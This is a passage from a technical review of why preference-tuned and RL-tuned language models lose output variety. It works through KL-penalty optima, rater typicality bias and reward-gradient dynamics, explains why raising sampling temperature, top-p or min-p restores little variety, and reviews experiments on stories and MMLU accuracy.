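An 80/20 split is roughly consistent with measured agreement between raters. If every comparison divided raters 80 to 20, two randomly chosen raters would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates of 68% for OpenAI's summarisation work and 72% for InstructGPT. Real comparisons vary, with some nearly unanimous and others close to even.

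With more than two answers, the formula uses the share of people who like each answer best, provided that their preferences fit an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and 20%, 15% and 10% choose three other policies. If the reference model gives all four answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the formula gives the minimum wage a probability of 99.996%.

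The same arithmetic could affect problem-solving. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. At β = 0.1, a model at the optimum would use coordinates in only 1.7% of attempts. If the problem can only be solved with coordinates, 16 attempts would have a 24% chance of including one that uses them, compared with near certainty under the original split.

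They also argue that the optimal policy would nearly always produce the same one of two synonyms, even when raters have no strong preference between them. The exception is a perfectly even split, which produces no reward gap and so leaves the odds between the two words the same as in the reference model. But a small preference or a small error in the reward model is enough to make one word dominate.

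### Ties, near-ties and the direction of the KL divergence

Tied rewards are common in RLVR, where every correct answer usually earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. Tied answers have a reward gap of zero, so by the odds formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), the optimum keeps the reference model's odds between them at any value of β. If the reference model produces one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does a model tuned to the optimum.

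GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a form of collapse because a good but unusual answer stays rare. But the correct answers are as varied relative to one another as they were before tuning, which in one sense is the opposite of collapse. The result explains why tuning doesn't make rare correct answers more common, but not why tuned models vary less than the models they came from.

Even a small difference in reward can make one answer far more likely than another. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, two answers that were equally likely before tuning end up with odds of more than 10⁴³ to 1 in favour of the higher-reward answer. A larger β makes the odds less extreme but also leaves more probability on bad answers.

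When answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more probable in the optimum. In one of their simulations, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer answer a reward of 1. The common answer is about 6.7 times as probable in the reference model, a log-probability difference of 1.9 nats. The two are equally probable in the optimum when β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. At β = 0.15, the common answer leads by 1.3 to 1. The rarer answer leads by 1.8 to 1 at β = 0.10 and by about ten billion to one at β = 0.01. Both answers have a substantial probability only within a limited range of β, and that range varies from pair to pair.

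A popular explanation for lost variety is the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty is the "reverse" KL, which averages over the tuned model's answers. Textbooks call it mode-seeking because a simple distribution that minimises it tends to concentrate on one peak of a complicated target. The "forward" KL averages over the reference model's answers instead, and is commonly said to cover every peak.

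GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition does not carry over to reward maximisation. A model flexible enough to match its target exactly will do so with either divergence, so what matters is the shape of the target. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds. For the even pair with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the formula gives odds of about 200 to 1. This is far milder than 10⁴³ to 1, but the better answer still gets 99.5% of the probability. Some training runs may already use the forward version by accident, because GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, may have estimated the forward KL when its designers meant to use the reverse.

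Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, are more favourable to changing the divergence. Their method, which continually refers back to the starting model's answers, improved both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. Both findings can hold, because GX-Chen and colleagues describe the optimum, while Li et al. measured what training reached. A reverse KL penalty is an average over answers the tuned model still gives, so once an answer has almost vanished, training hardly ever samples it. With Li et al.'s method, that answer still appears in training because the method keeps returning to the starting model's answers.

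GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment also shows that training can depart from the optimum. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. The optimum would keep the model's original odds of picking each number. But across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the standard runs collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start, but the theory of the optimum does not explain any run that settled on 2.

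### Raters' preference for familiar text

Everything so far takes the reward as given. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the reward itself favours conventional answers because human raters do. They call the raters' preference typicality bias, and draw on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

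A base model's log-probability is a convenient measure of how typical a text is, since the model learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

plus a noise term. Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r_true(y)/β ) · exp( α log π_ref(y)/β ) = π_ref(y)^γ · exp( r_true(y)/β )

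with γ = 1 + α/β. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so the optimum raises the reference probabilities to a power and exaggerates their differences. If two answers are equally useful and the reference model prefers one by 2 to 1, then γ = 3 turns this into 8 to 1. Among equally useful answers, the effect is the same as lowering a temperature applied to whole answers. Jokes and stories often have many roughly equal candidates, which is where Zhang and colleagues expect the bias to do most damage.

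They tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, measured each answer's log-likelihood per token under two large base models, and estimated α, which is how strongly that likelihood predicted the helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

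On the Bradley–Terry scale, an α of 0.57 means that an answer whose tokens are on average one nat more probable than another's would be preferred about 64% of the time. This bias is moderate, and one nat per token is a large difference in typicality.

The effect of this bias on the optimum is harder to judge. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, which would turn odds of 2 to 1 into about 100 to 1. But γ applies to the probability of the whole answer, while the test used log-likelihood per token. For a 100-token answer, the equivalent α is a hundred times smaller, and γ falls to about 1.06 at β = 0.1 or 1.57 at β = 0.01. The measured bias could therefore sharpen the distribution severely for one-word answers and much less for long ones.

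Matching answers on correctness also doesn't control for other qualities. A clearer or better organised answer may be both more probable under a base model and more helpful, in which case part of α reflects sound judgement by the raters. The test supports the claim that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show how much of this preference is bias.

### Maximising expected reward

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the cause in the most basic part of reinforcement learning, the maximisation of average reward. They analyse the path that training takes rather than its end point. In their simplified model, each possible answer i has its own logit, and training raises the average reward by continuous gradient ascent. Let pᵢ be an answer's current probability and aᵢ its advantage, meaning its reward minus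 the current average. They prove that

d/dt log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Training scales each answer's update by that answer's current probability. If two answers are equally good and better than average, the more common one therefore grows faster, which makes it more common still.

To see how strong this effect is, suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. The odds between the two correct answers start at 1.5 to 1. Under the equation, they reach about 4.8 to 1 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, and about 13 to 1 when it has fallen to 0.1%. The process slows as errors disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero. The less common answer vanishes only in the limit of unlimited training.

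Sinha and colleagues add that random differences can break an exact tie, after which feedback widens the gap. Such differences could also lead some runs in the task of choosing 1 or 2 to settle on the number the model had not favoured. In one of their own experiments, an agent trained with standard GRPO on a two-dimensional grid almost always went to the same one of four equally rewarding regions, even with an entropy bonus to encourage exploration.

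Sinha and colleagues' claim that the result holds regardless of KL regularisation is too strong. The equation describes gradient ascent on expected reward alone, while a KL penalty pulls the odds back towards those of the reference model. They themselves describe the penalty as opposing the collapse. The model is also very simple, because it gives each answer a separate logit. A language model has no such logits, and changing its weights to favour one answer affects many others.

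### Targets a model cannot reach

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers rewards that are either 0 or 1. Without a penalty, every distribution that gives only correct answers has the same perfect score, whether it repeats one answer or covers all of them. With a KL penalty, the optimal distribution approaches a specific one of these as the penalty's weight β approaches zero. Dymetman calls it the filtered model, which is the reference model with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. This extends to many answers the result that answers with equal reward keep their reference odds.

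A small β should therefore be harmless here if the model can represent the filtered distribution, but a model that writes one token at a time may be unable to. Producing every correct answer in the right proportions requires coordinating choices across the whole text, which is harder than learning to repeat one correct answer token by token.

When a model cannot match the ideal distribution, the objective ranks the imperfect alternatives, and a small β gives correctness much more weight than variety. Dymetman gives an example with five answers, three of them correct. One candidate model is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers close to their original proportions. A second is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Calculating the objective from his numbers gives the second model a higher score whenever β is below about 0.064, a value well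 within the usual range.

He then trained a toy model that generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model generates each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the last. The table shows how the trained model distributed probability across the sequences.

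| β | Where the probability went |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% on 000, the rest spread over about 18 other sequences |
| 0.2 | 63% on 000, 20% on 111, 14% on 222 |
| 0.1 | 97% on 000 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% on 000 |

The filtered model would have an entropy of about 2 nats, or 7.4 effective sequences, but the toy model ended with 0.04 nats. Dymetman found other settings of the same model that came much closer to the filtered distribution, but the objective never selected them because they gave more wrong answers. When he gave the model access to all the earlier tokens, so that it could represent the ideal exactly, gradient ascent still collapsed at small β.

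Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction because he has not proved that large language models behave like his toy model. It conflicts on one point with GX-Chen and colleagues, who dismiss the mode-seeking intuition because a flexible model can match its target. Dymetman thinks real language models are often not flexible enough to do so. If he is right, the direction of the KL divergence matters more than one would conclude from the optimum alone.

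### How the explanations fit together

The sharpest apparent conflict is over the KL penalty, and it arises because the two sides compare the same formula with different things. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving variety, while Slocum and colleagues say it causes the loss of variety. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already blamed KL regularisation for what it calls "preference collapse".

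Korbak and colleagues show that optimising reward alone leads to collapse, even if the reward is perfectly accurate and training explores every possibility, so any penalty helps by comparison. Slocum and colleagues instead compare the penalised optimum with the range of opinion among the raters, and by that standard the usual penalty is much too weak.

The reason is that a single coefficient, β, controls both parts of the penalty, the entropy bonus and the pull towards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Reproducing an 80/20 split requires an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, but the usual weight is 0.1 or less. Raising β to 1 would fix the bonus, but it would also make the pull towards the reference model at least ten times stronger and undo much of the tuning. Slocum and colleagues therefore propose giving entropy its own coefficient.

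In the expected-reward account, as in that of Korbak and colleagues, maximising reward pushes the model towards collapse and the penalty counteracts this. The expected-reward account adds a new mechanism, in which gradient ascent can favour the more common of two equally good answers even when the objective favours neither.

Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias more fundamental than any flaw in the algorithm, because it would persist even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. But its effect on the optimum depends on α/β, the strength of the bias divided by the weight of the penalty, so a large enough β would make the same bias barely matter. A small β would amplify any consistent preference in the data, whether for typical text, length or a polite tone.

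Two equally good answers with reference odds of 1.5 to 1 show how the mechanisms differ.

| Assumption | Resulting odds |
|---|---|
| Penalised optimum with equal rewards, any β | 1.5 to 1 |
| Penalised optimum with typicality bias, α equal to β | 2.25 to 1 |
| Reward alone, until wrong answers fall from 50% to 1% | 4.8 to 1 |
| Penalised optimum, β = 0.01, reward wrongly 0.1 higher for the common answer | about 33,000 to 1 |

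These effects can all occur in the same training run. The last row suggests that small, accidental reward differences may matter more than how training treats exact ties, at least in RLHF and DPO, where learned scores almost never tie.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero, which seems to rule out collapse altogether. In the paper, one model learns to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another learns to detect them, each with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. The formula for the optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β). The reference probability is positive because it comes from a softmax, and the multiplication can't make it zero as long as the reward is finite.

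The result is correct, but it shows only that no answer disappears completely, which is of little use for predicting variety in practice. In the 80/20 example, the minority answer keeps a probability of about one in a million. Someone who drew 200 answers, as Jang and colleagues did in their tests of GPT-4o, would have a 0.02% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Where training departs from the theory

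The formula describes the end point of perfect training, but developers usually stop well before it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. In that case, the length of training limits the collapse more than β does. The RLVR stage of Olmo 3 had no KL penalty, yet on average it removed little or no semantic diversity. Odds of a million to one therefore describe where training is heading, and the odds in a released model may be far less extreme.

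The formula also can't explain why summaries of the same post became less varied when Kirk and colleagues increased β. The details of optimisation can apparently affect variety more than the optimum the formula describes.

Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in the dataset they used and think much of it is random error. If so, some sharpening is useful, because it filters out careless judgements as a majority vote would. But the formula has the same effect on a sincere minority as on a careless one, since both produce the same split. Sharpening also amplifies errors in the reward model, with no such benefit. At β = 0.01, a spurious reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000.

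The theory of the optimum leaves out one cause of collapse. *ECHO* (2026) traces vocabulary collapse, a severe kind, to a shift in the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes its logits. DPO and similar methods compare a preferred answer with a rejected one, so a shift that affects both equally almost cancels out of the loss. The shift can therefore grow during training until one token outscores those the base model would have predicted. Penalising the shift prevented the collapse, even in runs up to three times the original length. Across runs, models that ranked unseen pairs of answers more accurately tended to get worse marks from an external judge (a correlation of −0.78), so a developer who watched only the ranking score could miss the problem. The evidence covers 17 base-model lineages but only two datasets.

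SFT needs a different explanation, because it involves no reward and no β. Korbak and colleagues point out that its loss is, in effect, a forward KL divergence from the example answers to the model. Its optimum is therefore the distribution of the examples, which fits the finding by Skobelev and colleagues that SFT can raise or lower a model's variety. Since SFT accounts for half or more of the lost variety in most of the stage comparisons, the theory of the penalised optimum can explain only part of the total.

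The two stages are still connected, because the SFT model normally serves as the reference model in preference tuning. An answer that SFT has made rare therefore has a low reference probability, and preference tuning will make it common again only if its reward is high enough to offset that.

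## Theory: what temperature can and cannot restore

Users can't change how a model was trained, but they can raise the sampling temperature, which shrinks every gap between logits. This looks like the reverse of preference tuning, and in one simple case it is exactly that. Suppose the reference model gave two single-token answers equal probability and preference tuning reached its optimum. The tuned odds are then the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, and sampling at T = 1/β restores the raters' odds. With β = 0.1, that means T = 10. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and with a real vocabulary the text would become incoherent well before 10.

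### How much heat a gap needs

Temperature divides the gap between two logits by T, so it turns the odds between two tokens into those odds to the power 1/T. If the gap at T = 1 is Δ nats, then

pᵢ(T) / pⱼ(T) = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^(1/T) = exp(Δ / T)

and the temperature that produces odds of R to 1 is

T = Δ / ln R

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a 70/30 split between two answers, they measured a gap of about 14 nats between the answers' log-probabilities. Sampling at temperature T divides this gap by T. A 70/30 split requires a gap of ln(70/30), or 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 16.5. At T = 2, the odds are still about 1,100 to 1, and a sample of 200 answers has a 17% chance of including the rarer one.

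| Gap (nats) | Odds at T = 1 | Odds at T = 2 | T needed for 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 1,100 to 1 | 33 to 1 | 8.3 |
| 14 | 1.2 million to 1 | 1,100 to 1 | 16.5 |

Some targets are even harder to reach. When the prompt asked for five options in the proportions 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5, GPT-4o's top two answers were more than 16 nats apart in log-probability. Jang and colleagues calculate that matching the 40:30 ratio between the first two would take a temperature of at least 56. For an even split, the target ratio R is 1 and ln R is zero, so no finite temperature is high enough unless the gap was already zero.

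With three or more answers, one temperature also has to correct several gaps at once, and it shrinks them all by the same factor. When the prompt asked for 50/30/20, GPT-4o's top two answers were 3.75 nats apart, so T = 7.3 would put those two in the right proportion. The third would also come out right only if it had started 6.7 nats behind the first.

### Why noise arrives before the alternatives

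The formula covers only two answers, not the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose that at some step the second-best answer has a millionth of the top token's probability, and that 100,000 junk tokens, such as word fragments and bits of code, each have a billionth. The last column of the table assumes that all 300 steps of a text look like this one.

| T | Top token | Second answer | All junk together | 300-token texts with no junk |
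|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 97% |
| 1.2 | 99.7% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 91% | 1 in 11,000 | 9% | fewer than one in a trillion |
| 2 | 24% | 1 in 4,200 | 76% | practically none |

At T = 1.2, most texts contain at least one junk token, while the second answer still has a probability of only 1 in 100,000. Raising the temperature favours junk because the least likely tokens gain the most proportionally. Going from a temperature of 1 to T multiplies a token's weight relative to the top token by exp(g(1 − 1/T)), where g is how far its log-probability starts below the top token's, in nats. At T = 1.5, this factor is 100 for the second answer and 1,000 for each junk token.

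Raising the temperature further doesn't solve this. The second answer is most frequent near T = 1.9, where it makes up about 1 draw in 4,000 and two thirds of all draws are junk. At T = 16.5, the ratio between the top two answers would be roughly 70 to 30, but together they would make up only about 1 draw in 20,000.

These numbers are invented, and a model that gives junk tokens less probability could be sampled at a higher temperature. But even if each junk token had only a trillionth of the top token's probability, junk as a whole would be more likely than the second answer at any temperature above 1.2. Slocum and colleagues show a two-sentence story about a doctor, sampled from a DPO model at T = 1.4, that starts with an almost normal sentence and ends in fragments of computer code.

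The software also applies the same temperature at every step. A story's plot may depend on a handful of words, but raising the temperature to vary them adds randomness at the other steps too, including those where only one token is correct, such as the second half of a name.

### What top-p does to a heated distribution

Raising the temperature and then cutting off the junk tokens with top-p does not reliably preserve a rare second answer. In the example at T = 1.5, the top token has a probability of 90.9%, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps only that token. A top-p of 0.95 keeps the second answer but also lets in about 45,000 junk tokens. Only a value between 0.90901 and 0.90910 would keep both answers and no junk. That window is as wide as the second answer's probability, so it is too narrow to hit when the answer is rare, and it moves from one step to the next.

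If junk has negligible probability, a top-p of 0.9 removes the second answer whenever the first is more than 9 times as likely. At T = 2, this removes any alternative that was more than 4.4 nats behind before temperature scaling.

The order in which temperature and top-p are applied also matters. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes top-p as the default in deployed chat systems, usually applied after temperature. Raising the temperature can then expand the set of tokens that top-p keeps, as it did for the peaked six-token distribution in the first section. If the software applied top-p first, it would keep only that distribution's top token, and no temperature could then bring the others back. Lowering the temperature before top-p can remove tokens from the set. In an example from *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), the Chinese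 word for "fox" has a more than 16% chance of being drawn as the next word among English candidates, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 removes it from the set that top-p keeps.

Top-k keeps the same tokens whether it is applied before or after temperature, because temperature never changes their ranking. With k = 2, it would keep only the two good tokens here, but it would also keep a bad token at every step that has only one good token.

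Min-p looks more promising in theory. Applied after heating with a fraction of 0.1, it keeps every token whose original probability was at least 0.1^T times the top token's. Between T = 6 and T = 9, that would keep the second answer and remove all the junk. At T = 2, it keeps only tokens that were originally at least 1/100 as probable as the top token. This also works only if every good token is more probable than every bad one, which was true by construction here but often won't be in real text.

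### Heating tokens and heating whole answers

So far temperature has acted on one token at a time, as it does in ordinary software. One could instead apply it to the probability of the whole answer. For an answer y of N tokens, the two versions are

token level: q(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_N)

sequence level: q(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Z

Each Zₜ is the sum of p(v)^(1/T) over every token v that could come at step t, given the tokens before it. Z is the sum of p(y′)^(1/T) over every possible answer y′. The numerators are identical. Z is the same for every answer, so it cancels when two answers are compared, and the more probable one stays more probable. The product of the Zₜ depends on the tokens in the answer, so it doesn't cancel, and the ranking can change. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls it a "common misconception" that the two versions are equivalent.

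Token-level heating can reverse the ranking of two answers. In a small example, a model opens with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, one continuation has a 70% probability and thirty others have 1% each. B has only one continuation. A's main answer therefore has a probability of 42% and B's has 40%. Token-level heating to T = 2 changes these to 12% and 45%, because the thirty less likely continuations after A gain probability at the expense of the main one. Sequence-level heating to the same temperature gives 18.0% and 17.5%, which preserves the original order.

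Slocum and colleagues see this as an important advantage, since the answers most raters prefer remain the most likely ones. But rare answers can still gain probability as a group when the order of individual answers is preserved. In the example, the thirty minor continuations together have 18% of the probability at T = 1, 43% after token-level heating and 64% after sequence-level heating. And if each Zₜ is the same for every prefix, the two kinds of heating are identical, so the 300-token example would contain just as much junk under either. Slocum and colleagues report that their sequence-level method, which works through training, produces output that stays readable at higher temperatures, but the preserved ranking can't be the whole reason.

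Sequence-level and token-level heating also treat the opening of an answer differently. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) derives exactly how the odds between two possible next tokens differ under the two methods. The difference depends on a generalised entropy of what follows each token. The paper states the result for sharpening, but the algebra also holds for heating. If one opening leads to a single continuation and another leads to 100 equally likely ones, sequence-level heating to T = 2 makes the second opening's odds 10 times higher than token-level heating does, because token-level heating ignores what comes later. This is useful if the 100 continuations are different plots, but harmful if they are nonsense.

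Sequence-level temperature is the version that would undo the sharpening if tuning reached its theoretical optimum. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, for example, typicality bias raises the reference probabilities of equally useful answers to the power γ, and a sequence-level temperature of γ would restore them exactly.

Nobody can compute Z exactly, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Karan and Du instead approximate sequence-level temperature by trial and error. Their program writes a draft, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable each version is. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this method with ordinary low temperature on 500 mathematics problems. The base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 62.8% with a token-level temperature of 0.25 and 70.6% with the sequence-level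 approximation at the same setting, which needed up to 160 rewrites per answer. The difference between token-level and sequence-level temperature therefore matters in practice, at least when the temperature is lowered. The comparison provides little evidence about raising it, where the aim is variety rather than a single correct answer.

### When heating fails to widen coverage

Verine and colleagues ask when a higher temperature makes a model cover more of the texts it ought to produce. They separate precision, roughly the share of the model's output that is plausible, from recall, the share of the target distribution that the output covers. Entropy can't stand in for recall, since random tokens raise it too. Nor is it enough to check which texts have a probability above zero, because a softmax gives every text some probability at any temperature. With P for the target, Q for the model and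 λ for a chosen threshold, they define

recall = Σ min( P(y), Q(y)/λ ), summed over all texts y

At λ = 0.1, a text counts as fully covered once the model gives it at least a tenth of its target probability.

Their general theorem puts a ceiling on recall:

recall ≤ (1/λ) · s · exp(ZN / T)

Here s is the share of all possible token sequences that are acceptable, N is the length, and Z is now the largest gap between any two logits. As T grows, the exponential falls towards 1 and the ceiling falls towards s/λ, which is tiny for any text of normal length. The theorem therefore shows that very high temperatures destroy coverage, but it is weak at ordinary settings because a ceiling above 1 rules nothing out. For example, if one token in a thousand is acceptable at each step and the largest gap is 25 nats, the ceiling stays above 1 until T reaches about 3.6. A larger gap raises this threshold.

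In their second, more informative argument, they imagine a model that matches the target everywhere except at two positions. At the first, it gives too little probability to some of the acceptable tokens. At the second, it gives a little probability to unacceptable ones. Raising the temperature corrects the first error but worsens the second. To put numbers into their formulas, suppose that 100 of 100,000 tokens are acceptable at each position. At the first position, half of the acceptable tokens together get only 10% of the probability. At the second, the unacceptable tokens get 1%.

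| T | Neglected token at the first position | Acceptable token at the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99% | 9.9% |
| 1.35 | 16% | 83% | 13.7% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 68% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 6.0% |

As temperature increases, the chance of a neglected but acceptable text rises a little, peaks near T = 1.35 and then drops below its starting value. Verine and colleagues prove that recall follows this pattern for low values of λ if acceptable tokens are a tiny part of the vocabulary or the model was already close to the target.

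To check the first condition, they counted how many tokens a strong model needs to cover most of its probability. For competitive programming problems, 0.03% of the vocabulary covered 90% of the probability, and 8% covered 99%. For stories, the figures were 3.9% and 25%. They used the step in each text that needed the most tokens, so a typical step needs fewer. But the model they used for the programming problems was a tuned assistant, which may leave out tokens that a person would accept.

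They also trained a small model to write multiplication problems with their answers, where the two numbers can be anything but the product must be correct. Recall rose with temperature and then fell to zero. On stories and programming problems, recall hardly rose before it fell. The programming result needs careful interpretation because they measured recall as pass@100 minus pass@1. A model that gets better at single attempts scores lower on that measure even if it still solves every problem it used to.

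Verine and colleagues conclude that a model should learn broad coverage first, so that users can lower the temperature when they want precision. One of their loss functions gives more weight to training tokens that the model finds unlikely. At their usual setting, a token with a probability of 1% counts about six times as much as one the model is sure of. On simple programming tasks, a small Olmo model trained in the ordinary way reached its best recall, 0.47, at T = 1.6, with a precision of 0.20. When trained with the new loss, it reached a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.21 at T = 1. The gain is modest, and they found the new losses less stable in training.

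### Tuned models do not have flattened logits

*Generative AI mode collapse* says that tuning makes temperature useless "due to flattened logits", so that the distribution is the same at every temperature. The observation is roughly right, but the explanation is backwards. Flat logits are equal, so they give every token the same probability. Temperature would have no effect on such a model, but it would produce random tokens rather than the same answer every time.

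The gaps are large in collapsed models. When Jang and colleagues added the tuning update to Qwen2.5's base weights, the average probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.85. This raised its odds against all the other answers combined from 1.4:1 to 5.6:1, an increase of about 1.4 nats in log odds. An instruction can also widen a gap, as the request for a 70/30 split did in GPT-4o. Output from a collapsed model looks the same at T = 0.5 and T = 2 because one answer still dominates after the gap is halved. For example, T = 2 reduces odds of 1,000,000:1 in an answer's favour to 1,000:1.

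If the logits were flat, they would no longer indicate which alternatives are good. When the gaps between logits are large, the ranking may still be sound, and a remedy needs to sample the second and third answers more often without also sampling from the low-probability tail.

### Where temperature should work

Temperature is most likely to restore variety when the alternatives trail the most likely answer by only a few nats of log-probability. When GPT-5.4 was asked for a number between 1 and 100, its most frequent answer made up 11% of the draws, which makes it about 11 times as likely as a number with a uniform 1% share. At T = 2, that ratio would shrink to 3.3 to 1. The same setting would barely change Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers if its 200 identical answers reflect a gap like GPT-4o's.

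Temperature also works better when the answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice question or a point on a survey scale. A junk token can then appear at only one position instead of 300, and the software can discard any answer that isn't on the list. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that token-level and sequence-level temperature coincide on the last token of an answer, so they are the same for a single-token answer. Slocum and colleagues describe ordinary temperature as effective for multiple-choice questions and damaging for longer text.

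Raising the temperature can weaken a model's preference but not reverse it. If a model favours "agree" on a question where most people disagree, a higher temperature moves its answers closer to an even split but never makes "disagree" the more likely answer.

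## Experiments that vary temperature and top-p

In theory, raising the temperature restores variety when the alternatives' log-probabilities are only a few nats below the most likely option's, and adds mostly noise when they are further below. Experiments on tuned models broadly support this, but many use only temperatures at or below T = 1, so they can measure only how much variety a lower temperature removes. Above T = 1, it is hard to tell new ideas from broken text.

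### Stories at temperatures up to 1

D K and Hatzel repeated their story experiment with three checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, one each after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They tried every combination of five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and four top-p values from 0.85 to 1.0. They again measured self-similarity, which is how often a judge finds a story closer to another story from the same source than to one from a different source.

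At a top-p of 0.9, the SFT model's self-similarity fell from 99.2% at T = 0.2 to 76.9% at T = 1.0. Temperature barely changed the self-similarity of the two later checkpoints, and top-p had no consistent effect on any of the three. The extra variety didn't bring the SFT model's stories much closer to human ones. Even at T = 1.0, the judge rarely matched them with a human story when a model's story was also an option.

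The sweep stops at T = 1.0, so it doesn't test whether higher temperatures restore variety. Temperatures below 1.0 sharpen the model's distribution. The SFT model lost its variety at T = 0.2, while the preference-tuned models apparently had so little at T = 1.0 that sharpening made no visible difference.

The test could also miss modest changes. If two stories from one model grow further apart but are still closer to each other than either is to a human story, self-similarity stays high. The judge, a small model trained on GPT-5's decisions, agreed with human judges 77% of the time, compared with 82% for the embedding method in the main experiment.

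### Exam accuracy at four settings

Yang and colleagues expected sampling settings to matter less for tuned models, because a low branching factor leaves few alternatives for the settings to add or remove. They tested this on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and had the models write out their reasoning before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives the drop from the first setting to the last as a percentage of the first score.

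| Model | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | T = 0.6, top-p 1.0 | T = 1.0, top-p 0.9 | T = 1.0, top-p 1.0 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 78.5 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 70B base | 78.0 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.0 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 54.0 | 53.5 | 47.0 | 37.0 | 31.5% |

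In both Llama pairs, the tuned model lost less than its base model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is an exception to Yang and colleagues' summary that tuned models typically lose less than 10%. It lost about as much as the 70-billion-parameter base model, so size seems to matter here as well as tuning.

The branching factor doesn't fully explain the differences either. On these questions, at T = 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, the factor was 1.23 for the DeepSeek model and 1.28 for Llama 3 70B Instruct. The DeepSeek model had fewer alternatives at each step, yet its accuracy fell three times as much.

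Top-p mattered more at the higher temperature. Raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 1.5 points at T = 0.6 and by 7 points at T = 1.0. In the story sweep, top-p had no consistent effect. The two results are compatible because one improbable token can make a calculation wrong, while a story can contain an odd word and keep the same plot.

A model's accuracy can also be stable whether or not its answers vary. It could solve a problem by a different route each time and always be right, or it could repeat the same wrong answer. The test measures how well a model keeps its accuracy under looser sampling, but it gives little information about how many different answers the model produces.

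Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model can change course partway through an answer. They cut off the DeepSeek model's answers after 25 or 200 tokens and sampled new continuations from there. Accuracy fell substantially at both points. They conclude that the model's answer becomes tied to one line of reasoning, and they recommend branching early, while the branching factor is still high, to get several different answers.

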